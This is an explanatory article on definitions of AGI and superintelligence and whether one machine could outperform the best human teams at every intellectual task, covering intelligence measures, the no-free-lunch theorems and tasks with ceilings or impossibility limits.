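# Whether a General Machine Intelligence Could Outperform the Best Human Teams at Every Intellectual Task, Including Programming

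## The claim and where it comes from

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at thinking in general, not just at one game or one kind of calculation. A demanding version of the idea is that a single general-purpose AI system could do at least as well as the best group of human experts on every intellectual task, and better wherever there is room for improvement. An intellectual task is one where success depends on thinking and the inputs and outputs are information, such as proving a theorem or working out from a log file why a server crashed. Programming is such a task. Since an AI system is itself largely software, a machine that outdid the best programmers might also be able to build a better version of itself.

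Whether any machine could do this depends heavily on five parts of the claim, each of which a writer can set higher or lower:

1. How general the system is. AlphaGo, the program with which the AI company Google DeepMind beat the world's best Go players, plays Go and nothing else. A chatbot will produce an answer to almost any question in words. Other designs would fall in between, for instance one that engineers have to retrain for each new field.
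2. Which tasks count. "Every task" leaves no exceptions. "Virtually all" leaves some without naming them, and a system that wins at "most" tasks may still fail at a great many.
3. What outperforming means. A machine could be better on average or every single time, at equal cost or at any cost. On some tasks nobody can be better: two competent players of noughts and crosses always draw.
4. Which humans are the standard. Candidates include a typical adult, the best living expert in each field, and the best team that money and time could assemble.
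5. What "programming itself" means. Programming can be one more activity on the list, as when a system writes payroll software on request. Or the machine may change the very program that it consists of. One can happen without the other. A superb programmer with no access to its own code improves nothing about itself, while a spam filter that adjusts its settings as mail comes in changes itself without being able to write a line of code.

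### Basic terms

Most of the AI systems that researchers now compare with experts are language models or are built around one. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. It writes by picking a continuation, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers the program uses in its calculations. Bigger models have many billions of them. Engineers start with random values and run a training procedure over enormous amounts of text. The procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the words that actually came next get a higher probability. Later training rewards useful answers, correct proofs or code that passes its tests.

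Training a model changes its parameters. Running it uses those parameters to respond to requests and normally leaves them unchanged. Information the model picks up during a conversation is held only in the text it is processing, and is lost when that text is removed unless other software stores it. Extra computing power can still improve a model's responses after training. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call this test-time scaling in *From AGI to ASI*, a report Google DeepMind published in June of that year. Their examples include having a model write out a long chain of reasoning, and generating many answers and selecting one. A claim that a system got better can therefore mean either that engineers trained a new model or that they gave the old one more computing power to respond.

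An instance is one running copy of a model. A model is a set of files, so an operator with enough computers can start thousands of instances from the same parameters. Genewein and colleagues point out that the operator can copy a system's memory state as well as its code, so a new instance can continue exactly where the old one left off.

An agent is a system that acts in a loop, and today it is usually a language model with some software around it. The model writes an instruction, such as a command to open a file or run a program. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and returns the result to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the job is finished or the budget runs out. This lets an agent run a program it has written, read the error message and try a repair, while a chatbot would hand over the program with the error still in it.

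A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred programming problems with automatic tests. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems with one another and sometimes with people. A high score is evidence about performance on those tasks under those conditions, and extending the conclusion to "every task" requires further argument. Genewein and colleagues list measuring general intelligence above the human level with any finite benchmark as an unsolved problem.

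Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a general system roughly as capable as one typical person on most intellectual tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a general system that exceeds human performance on virtually all of them, though writers disagree about which humans it has to exceed. Genewein and colleagues place a system that equals human experts across a broad set of tasks, without surpassing them, in the wide gap between the two. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are but still lack generality.

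### Self-improvement at Dartmouth, and Good's ultraintelligent machine

In August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues proposed that ten people spend two months of the following summer studying artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The researchers wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans", and "improve themselves".

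Their list of research problems then includes a three-sentence entry on self-improvement. They wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably do things best described as self-improvement, that some schemes for this existed and deserved study, and that the question could probably be studied abstractly too. The first claim is a guess about how intelligent machines would behave. The entry doesn't compare the machine with any human or specify whether it would rewrite its program or merely learn.

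Elsewhere in the proposal, McCarthy and colleagues granted that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but said the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". They did not argue in print that a machine that programs better than people would therefore remove the obstacle to its own improvement, though a reader could infer this from the two remarks.

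Ten years after the Dartmouth text, the British mathematician Irving John Good took a very similar position, but he added a level of ability measured against people, which the earlier text lacked. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The definition covers every intellectual activity, and the human standard is the cleverest individual, presumably chosen afresh for each activity. The machine therefore has to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best lawyer at law, but it does not have to beat a team of mathematicians working together. Read literally, "far surpass all" is impossible, because people already do some activities, such as playing noughts and crosses, as well as they can be done, but Good probably did not mean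 to include these.

I. J. Good counted the design of machines, which includes hardware as well as programs, among the intellectual activities. He inferred that an "intelligence explosion" would follow once an ultraintelligent machine existed, so the link between general ability and self-improvement is about as old as the definition of such a machine. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but no one did.

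### From the best individual to the best group

Much of the wording in later discussion comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) described a superintelligence as an intellect that is far cleverer than "the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among these fields. "Practically every" is a little weaker than Good's "all", and it is debatable whether Good's "intellectual activities" included wisdom and social skills. Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence is conscious and what it is made of. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue.

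Bostrom wrote that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, although they can do a number of things that no individual can, because they are not intellects and they perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

Bostrom's remark about conversation is a fair warning that groups don't outperform individuals at everything, so "the best human team" will sometimes be a team of one. His denial that a company is an intellect is harder to apply consistently, because he allowed a network of computers to count as one and did not explain in his definition what it has that a network of people lacks. If some tasks are beyond every individual, as he conceded, then a machine could be much smarter than the best brains and still do worse than an organisation at those tasks. Chip design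 may be an example, since he said in a note to the same paper that producing one new chip takes about 400 engineers.

Sixteen years later, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he gave a shorter definition, under which an intellect qualifies if it thinks far better than "humans" do in almost all domains "of interest". This definition refers to "humans" instead of the best brains, so a reader has to decide whether that means typical people, outstanding ones or people working together. He also added "of interest", which excludes tasks that nobody cares about but leaves open whose interest counts.

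Genewein and colleagues define an ASI as a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts, up to the size of an entire research field, on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins) do not qualify, because each is superhuman in only one domain. Genewein and colleagues say they set the bar this high to avoid having to define precisely where an individual ends and a collective begins. The same problem arises for machines, where they allow one ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so the comparison can be between a group of copies and a group of people. Their bar for AGI is much lower, since an AGI needs only to match the median human on most cognitive tasks.

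### Definitions in surveys and in politics

AI Impacts (2022), a project that surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, and defined it as the point when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". It told respondents to ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is an advantage in itself. In the 2016 round of the survey, it gave the example of being accepted as a jury member.

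This definition differs from Good's and Bostrom's. "Every task" includes physical work, so a machine that could do all intellectual work but could not fold laundry would not qualify. Cost also counts, so a machine that beat every expert at ten times the price would not qualify either. "Unaided" rules out human help. The human standard is vague, since "human workers" could mean average or excellent workers, alone or in firms.

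The same term has also been defined less strictly. *High-level machine intelligence*, which reports a survey of the general public by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines it as machines doing almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each. Both the tasks and the median human are those of "today". GovAI noted that the researchers' survey had used a stricter definition, so the two groups were answering different questions when they made their forecasts.

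The exact wording matters more when someone proposes a ban. On 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), a group of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised the appeal, which also required strong public support before the ban could be lifted. The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most cognitive tasks" instead. A system that outperformed everyone on 60% of cognitive tasks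 would meet the press release's definition but fall far short of the preamble's. "All humans" is also ambiguous. It most naturally means each person separately, but it could also mean all of humanity working together, which would be a harder standard than any expert team.

| Source | Term | Human standard | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | ultraintelligent machine | any individual, however clever | all intellectual activities |
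| Bostrom, 1998 | superintelligence | the best human brains | practically every field, social skills included |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | superintelligence | "humans" | virtually all domains of interest |
| AI Impacts, 2016 and 2022 | high-level machine intelligence | human workers, on quality and cost | every task, physical ones included |
| GovAI | high-level machine intelligence | the median human today | almost all economically relevant tasks |
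| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | superintelligence | all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | ASI | large collectives of experts | virtually all tasks and domains |

No row in the table has the most demanding entry in both of the last two columns. Good allowed no exceptions but compared his machine with individuals, while Genewein and colleagues compare theirs with groups but allow exceptions. The claim that one system could outperform the best teams at every intellectual task is therefore stronger than either definition, and an argument that supports one of them may not support the claim. The exceptions could matter a great deal, because a system might outperform expert groups on virtually all tasks, with AI design among the few exceptions. It would then be an ASI on the 2026 definition and still depend on people for its next improvement.

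## What makes a system general rather than narrow

A system is general if it can perform, or learn to perform, tasks across many unrelated domains without engineers rebuilding it for each. Either ability is enough. A chatbot whose parameters no longer change can answer questions on tax law and organic chemistry, but it will be no better at either a year after its release. A newborn child can do almost nothing but will learn a great deal. A system that outperformed expert teams at every intellectual task would need a lot of both abilities, because new tasks keep turning up and no fixed set of skills covers them all.

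### Breadth of skill and speed of learning

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that AI researchers had mostly measured skill at particular tasks, and that such skill is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. If a person plays chess very well, we can infer that the person is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its programmers may have written the chess knowledge into it or trained it on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, Chollet wrote, developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like, which hides how well it would cope with anything else.

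Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over some range of tasks. This depends on what the system already knew (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience) and how far the new situations differed from the ones it had practised on (the generalization difficulty). *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) defines it more simply as the speed of acquiring a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire it. If one program reaches the strength of a good club player at a new board game after 200 practice games and another does so after 2 million, the two would be about evenly matched. On Chollet's definition, though, the first is far more intelligent, provided that its designers did not build in knowledge of the game.

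Generalization comes in degrees. A program that plays noughts and crosses by looking up every possible position doesn't generalize at all, because it faces no uncertainty. An image classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs generalizes locally, within one known task. Chollet's examples of the next degree, broad generalization, are a car that can drive itself anywhere and a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet reserved the word "generality" for extreme generalization across the tasks and domains of human experience. In 2019 he thought that only humans, and possibly some other intelligent species, had achieved extreme generalization, and that arguably no AI system had achieved even broad generalization.

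He added that a test task should be new to the developers as well as to the system. In the 1960s, a program named ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its programmer had worked out how to solve such puzzles and coded the method, so the program's success mostly reflected his intelligence.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether such a broad notion reduces to it. Efficiency matters only indirectly to the claim about expert teams. A machine that learned slowly and at enormous expense would still satisfy the claim if it ended up ahead of every team on every task. But for some tasks, more examples are not available at any price. If archaeologists find only forty short inscriptions in an unknown script, a system that needs a million examples will fail to decipher them.

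### Levels and scores measured against people

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) classifies a system by what it can do, regardless of how. It rates narrow and general systems separately on six levels of performance. Level 0 is no AI. Level 1, Emerging, means doing as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Levels 2 to 4, Competent, Expert and Virtuoso, mean reaching at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and Level 5, Superhuman, means outperforming everyone. A general system has to reach a level on most tasks to be rated at it.

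*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) places IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and AlphaGo among the narrow virtuosos in its version of the grid. Summarizing the framework in *Levels of AGI*, Morris (2024) rated the language models of the time "Emerging" in the general column, although they performed at the Competent or even the Expert level on some narrow tasks. The framework includes learning to some extent. One of its six principles is to include metacognitive tasks, which involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill.

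If systems are classified only as narrow or general, one that can do three unrelated things may end up in the same category as one that can do three thousand. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises it, that generality is not a yes-or-no property. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they instead use five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered. An agent at the fourth level can operate across most human cognitive domains.

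The percentiles also depend on who counts as a skilled adult. A fair comparison for a machine that translates from Hungarian leaves out people who speak no Hungarian, but it is unclear whether it includes everyone who speaks both languages or only professional translators. The same machine could be at the 95th percentile of one group and the 40th of the other. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) likewise concludes that the mapping from percentiles to levels needs to be specified further. Like Good's definition, the top row compares the machine with people one at a time, so a machine could reach Level 5 and still lose to a team.

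*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaces the narrow and general columns with a profile of scores in ten domains, each worth 10 points. It defines AGI as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, a higher bar than the typical person used in most definitions. Its test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Psychologists developed the theory by analysing a century of results from human ability tests. The test leaves out physical skills such as dexterity.

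| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Storage here means keeping information from recent experience, such as the name of someone the system met yesterday. Retrieval means recalling stored knowledge quickly and without making things up.

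The total depends heavily on the choice of domains. GPT-5 scored 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. A test of those school subjects alone would have given it 97%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice and that a total can mislead. A system with 90 points and a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

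No domain can earn more than 10 points, so a system that outdid every living mathematician would get the same mathematics score as one that had only mastered the material in the test. This cap suits a definition of AGI, but it means the score cannot show how far a machine has surpassed people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes another list of human cognitive abilities for testing machines. It argues that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare machines robustly with people.

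### The Legg-Hutter measure

In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that doesn't refer to people at all. They had collected about 70 definitions of intelligence and, as Chollet recounts, condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula gives that sentence a mathematical form:

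Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent whose intelligence we want to measure, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each of the agent's actions with an observation and a reward. Chess against a particular opponent, with a reward for winning, is one environment.
- E is the set of all computable environments, which are the ones that some computer program could simulate.
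- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. A program that prints a million alternating zeros and ones can be very short. For a million coin tosses there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of results.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for more.
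- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits and weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist scores 1 in the simplest and 0 in the others, so its total is 0.25. A generalist scores 0.6 in all three, so its total is 0.6 × (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.03125), or about 0.244. The specialist scores slightly higher overall, even though it fails completely in two of the three environments.

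Small changes reverse the result. With equal weights, the specialist would score 0.33 and the generalist 0.6. Adding a fourth environment of 5 bits, in which the generalist again scores 0.6 and the specialist 0, would raise the generalist's score to about 0.263. If we measured complexity in a different programming language, in which the first environment took 3 bits and the second took 2, the generalist's score would stay the same, but the specialist's would drop to 0.125.

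The real measure also depends on the choice of language, because K(μ) is always defined relative to a particular language or machine. Switching languages changes each complexity by at most a constant, since a program of fixed length can translate from one to another. Mathematicians often treat the choice as unimportant for this reason, but a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, accept that the choice may matter in practice.

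Critics object that average performance across all computable worlds is the wrong thing to measure if we want systems that are useful in this one. A contract between a particular buyer and seller, with their history and the local law, takes many bits to describe, so the task of drafting it has, by itself, almost no weight in the average. A machine could improve at the jobs people pay experts for with little change in its score. One remedy is to count only tasks of human interest, but a strict cut-off would invalidate many of the mathematical results that make the measure attractive, and someone would still have to decide what interests humans.

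### AIXI as the upper limit

Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives simpler ones higher probabilities. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to shift probability toward the hypotheses that predicted the observation. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward across the remaining hypotheses. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because trying something unfamiliar has a high expected reward whenever the information is likely to increase later rewards.

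AIXI is the best agent on average, but it can still lose in a particular environment. Suppose an environment begins with a choice between two doors, and the wrong one ends all chance of reward. An agent built for that environment always picks the right door, while AIXI has to guess. So even AIXI, a theoretical ideal, cannot outperform purpose-built agents on every computable task. This doesn't rule out a machine that outperforms human teams on every task people set, because people also have to guess in such situations.

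Nobody can build AIXI, because it depends on quantities that no program can compute. Finding the shortest program that simulates an environment would require ruling out every shorter candidate. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general method can tell which will eventually stop. Programs can approximate AIXI more closely with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force versions need very rapid growth in computing power to produce steady gains.

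They also point out that AIXI is a learning procedure, so it should be compared with a language model's design and training method. Comparing it with a finished model would be unfair, because the model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, while AIXI has yet to observe anything. The Legg-Hutter score includes the period in which an agent is still learning, so learning quickly raises an agent's score. The measure therefore covers both kinds of generality but doesn't separate them.

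### The no-free-lunch theorems

Some writers cite a mathematical result to argue that general intelligence is impossible. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem is given the same weight. A related result applies to learning from examples.

Suppose a program reads the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and has to predict the third, and all eight possible sequences are equally likely. After 00, the third bit is 0 in one sequence and 1 in another, and the same is true of every other beginning. So a program that always repeats the second bit is right half the time, and so is one that always predicts the opposite. No program can do better, because the first two bits contain no information about the third.

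The standard reply is that the tasks we meet are not a uniformly random sample of all possible tasks. If 000 and 111 each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six sequences 1/12 each, the program that repeats the last bit is right two times out of three. The world has similar regularities (objects stay where people left them, and words follow grammar), and a learner that assumes some regularity does better than one that doesn't. Legg and Hutter make such an assumption by giving simple environments more weight. Chollet distinguishes any task that someone could practically tackle in our universe from "any task at all" in the sense of the theorems.

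The theorems also apply to people. Averaged over all possible problems, the best team of experts would do no better than random guessing, so the theorems give no reason to expect a team to beat a machine.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, draw a different lesson from the theorems. They argue that if a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a finite set will do better on that set. This argument goes beyond the theorems and holds only if each task needs its own share. Learning to read, for example, helps both a future lawyer and a future doctor. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, and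 they cite evidence that it can hurt when the tasks compete for the model's capacity. How much structure intellectual tasks have in common is an empirical question that no theorem about all possible problems can answer.

### Five cases

Deep Blue was about as narrow as a system can be. In 1997 it beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match, winning two games, drawing three and losing one. According to *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, the computer contained 480 chips designed for chess. In Chollet's terms, nearly all of its skill came from priors, and it could not have learned draughts without new engineering.

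AlphaFold can predict the structures of proteins that were not in its training data, so it has learned more than a set of stored answers. But each new protein is another instance of the same task. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute its success to training and design choices made for that one task. It is narrow by every definition above, despite being far more useful than many broader systems.

AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, is harder to classify. A single learning algorithm mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. The computer engineer Daylen Yang told Scientific American that it did so without much built-in knowledge of any particular game. However, DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that played chess could not play Go. Each trained program was narrow, but the procedure that produced them was somewhat general, since it worked for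 several board games with exact rules and a clear winner. The procedure was not efficient in Chollet's sense. The self-play ran on 5,000 of Google's specialised processors and involved far more games than any human plays.

The fourth case is a bundle of specialists behind a router, a program that passes each request to the right specialist. In 2019 the engineer K. Eric Drexler described a similar future, "Comprehensive AI Services", in which many services each do a bounded job and together cover the range of a general intelligence. A user who saw only the answers might not be able to tell such a bundle from a single general system. But the bundle would fail on a request that fitted none of its specialists, and it might fail on one that needed two of them at once, such as explaining a chess blunder to a child. Drexler's collection includes services that develop new services, so the bundle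 as a whole can learn even if each part is fixed.

Whether a bundle counts as one system depends on where we draw the boundary. Many large language models contain their own router, which sends each piece of text through a small part of the model's parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues treat this as evidence for specialization and say that such models are general only in appearance. But they concede that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry might match a protein specialist if it recovered specialization internally, through routing or dedicated parts. If one system can include routed parts, this concession removes much of the conflict between their view and the possibility of a general machine. A fair test might be whether the whole system can take on a task its builders did not foresee without further work from them.

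A present-day language model clearly has breadth, but it is less obvious whether it can learn. Within a conversation it can pick up the rules of an invented game from a description and play it, which looks like fast learning from little experience. But it does not keep the rules afterwards, which is why GPT-5 could score 10 for mathematics and 0 for memory storage. Software around the model can save notes and feed them back later, which in practice partly repairs the defect. Hendrycks and colleagues call such repairs "capability contortions" because they use one strength to cover for a weakness, and they doubt that long stretches of text can replace memory for work that builds on days or weeks of experience. A user who cares only about results can reply that a person with a notebook is also using a contortion. The objection to contortions has force when the notes become too long for the model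 to use well, and then the failure should show up in the results.

It is also hard to find tasks that are new to a language model. Its training text contains so many puzzles, exams and programs that a good answer may come from general ability or from a near-copy in the data. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing the questions, or asking similar but distinct ones, to find out which.

### Is human intelligence general?

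Most definitions of AGI use people as the model of generality. Goldfeder and colleagues call this circular because it defines generality in human terms and then declares humans general. In their view, evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, such as walking and reading faces, and our blind spots keep us from noticing the tasks we are bad at. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player ever. They write that he is not good at chess compared with a modern chess program, and that it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better than he does.

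LeCun had said publicly that human intelligence isn't general, and in December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, contradicted him on X. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do every possible task well, which no one claims people have. Hassabis said the brain is general in the way that a Turing machine (the mathematical model of a computer that can run any program) is. Given enough time, memory and data, he argued, the brain could learn anything computable. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

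Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Brains would therefore fail as a model of generality even if they were equivalent to Turing machines.

Both arguments lead to implausible conclusions. By Hassabis's criterion, a home computer from the 1980s is as general as a brain, because it could also run any program if it had unlimited time and memory. And every physical system can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, because most mathematical functions have no description shorter than a complete table of their values. If this limit makes people narrow, no physical system could count as general, and the word would be useless.

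The Carlsen example is more about level of skill than range. It shows that the limit of human skill at chess is low by machine standards. It doesn't show that people can't learn chess, or that a mind shaped by evolution for other purposes is confined to those purposes. Chollet points out that people today handle situations that none of their ancestors met while the species was evolving, and chess is a good example. He agrees that human intelligence is "general" only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call that a contradiction in terms, but most uses of the word are limited in a similar way. A general hospital, for example, treats only people.

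They propose replacing the term with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could adapt to exceed people at any task people can do and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They measure it by how fast the system learns new skills. This is close to Chollet's kind of generality, which they say their definition most resembles, but it sets a higher standard relative to humans. It is also close to the claim about outperforming expert teams, although it doesn't specify whether the humans work alone or together.

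A *Nature* comment of February 2026 by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks is at the opposite end of the dispute. Its title asks whether AI already has human-level intelligence and answers that "the evidence is clear". Goldfeder and colleagues count it among the claims that AGI has already arrived. They object that language alone is not enough for intelligence, and point to the test of making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Part of that test is an intellectual task, such as working out from a video feed where the coffee is likely to be, but handling the kettle is a physical skill.

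The verdict in *Nature* and the 57% that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 four months earlier may be closer than they look. A person who could no longer form new memories would score zero on one of the ten domains, but most of us would still call that person intelligent. Whether a missing faculty rules out human-level intelligence depends partly on how we define the term. The definition matters less for a claim about every intellectual task, because some tasks require remembering what happened last week.

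Testing the claim about expert teams requires a range of tasks and a human result on each, whether or not people are general. Goldfeder and colleagues may be right that, with equal resources, a specialist machine will always beat a general one in the specialist's field. A general machine could then lose to AlphaFold at predicting protein shapes and still do better than every human team, unless the teams are allowed to use AlphaFold.

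## What "every intellectual task" and "outperform" can mean

The claim that a machine could outperform the best human teams at every intellectual task is false if taken literally, because on some tasks a ten-year-old already does as well as possible. Several kinds of task cause similar problems, and each requires a small change to the claim. These changes need to exclude enough tasks that the claim isn't trivially false, but excluding every task on which a machine might lose would make it trivially true.

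### Ceilings and chance

Noughts and crosses has a ceiling on performance, since competent players always draw. Adding up a column of figures has one too, at least if we score only accuracy. If we also score speed, a machine could beat a careful accountant, so whether a task has a ceiling depends on the scoring.

In some tasks, perfect performance is too far off to limit anyone in practice. Any real Go player, for example, could still improve. The game has about 10^172 possible positions, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that optimal play is out of reach in a game that complex.

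Outperforming has to mean getting a better expected score (the average over many repetitions), because no machine could win every contest that involves luck. If a machine and a team each call 100 tosses of a fair coin, both can expect to get 50 right, but the team will call more tosses correctly than the machine about 47% of the time by luck alone.

### Tasks that nobody can do

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. A proof that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936 shows that no program can do this correctly in every case. If a checker were always right, we could write a second program that takes the text of any program, uses the checker to predict whether that program stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever".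 When the second program is given its own text, whatever the checker predicts about it will be wrong, so no checker can always be right.

Genewein and colleagues list the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem among the limits on any superintelligence. No human team has a method for deciding every case of the halting problem either, though some philosophers have used Gödel's theorem to argue that human mathematicians can do things no machine can.

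The proof still allows a machine to do well on particular programs. A program whose only instruction is to start again will obviously never stop. A program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one, is much harder to judge, because the answer would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. "Decide whether each program stops, for as many of these 1,000 programs as you can in a month" is a reasonable task, and the theorem doesn't prevent a machine from getting all 1,000 right.

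Other tasks are possible in principle but take too long. A delivery company may want the shortest round trip through a set of towns. For 20 towns there are about 6 × 10^16 possible trips, and for 60 towns about 7 × 10^79, which is close to common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good methods avoid checking every trip, but the problem is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other difficult problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. If they are right, neither the machine nor the team will be able to find the shortest trip in the worst cases once there are enough towns.

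Genewein and colleagues add that these limits often concern only the worst cases, and that approximate methods often do well with far less computation. A route 1% longer than the shortest one is good enough for most delivery companies, so a machine could beat a team at finding good routes even if neither could guarantee the best. They also mention that AI systems have produced "candidate refutations" of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast the computation needed for the worst cases must grow as problems get larger. A candidate could still turn out to be wrong when checked. Even a correct refutation would not make the hardest cases easy, and a human team with a computer could use the new method too.

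### Being the right person, knowing the right facts, having a laboratory

Only the witness to a car crash can give her own testimony. A machine with footage from three cameras could describe the crash more accurately than she can, but its description would not be her testimony. A team of accident experts couldn't give her testimony either, so the limit isn't specific to machines.

One way to identify such tasks is to ask whether the score would change if a different author had produced the same words. A proof is just as valid whoever wrote it, but a letter of condolence usually means more from an old friend than from a stranger. We can exclude the part of the letter's effect that depends on who wrote it and still count finding the right words as an intellectual task.

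Tasks that depend on private knowledge need a different fix. If the question is what a woman's late grandmother used to call her, her family will beat any machine that hasn't been told. Giving the humans and the machine the same facts solves this, but experts also know things that they can't write down. An experienced negotiator may sense during a video call that the other side is about to walk out, without being able to explain why. It seems fairer to count this as skill and require the machine to match it from the same video than to treat it as private information and exclude the task, because much of what makes people experts is like this.

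Many intellectual tasks depend on physical experiments, which are not themselves intellectual tasks. If a drug takes 60 days to show an effect in mice, even a brilliant researcher has to wait 60 days. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about anything that nobody can simulate precisely enough, such as the weather, living organisms or an economy. The machine and the human team should therefore have the same access to a laboratory. The machine could still outperform the team by choosing its experiments better. If it needed 5 rounds of 60 days and the team needed 20, it would finish in 300 days and the team in 1,200.

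### Tasks built against the machine

A critic could also design a task that the machine is bound to fail, such as "say something this machine will not predict". Suppose the machine first writes down the word it predicts a contestant will say, and the contestant wins if the prediction is wrong. If the machine always produces the same output from the same input, a team with a copy of it can run the copy, read the prediction and say another word. But when the machine is the contestant, it can't succeed in both roles, because the contestant wins only if the prediction is wrong. The proof that no program can solve the halting problem uses the same trick.

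The trick also works on people. "Name a word that nobody on this team will name today" is impossible for the team and easy for almost anyone else. If tasks may refer to the contestants, no person, team or machine can be best at all of them, so we should exclude such tasks.

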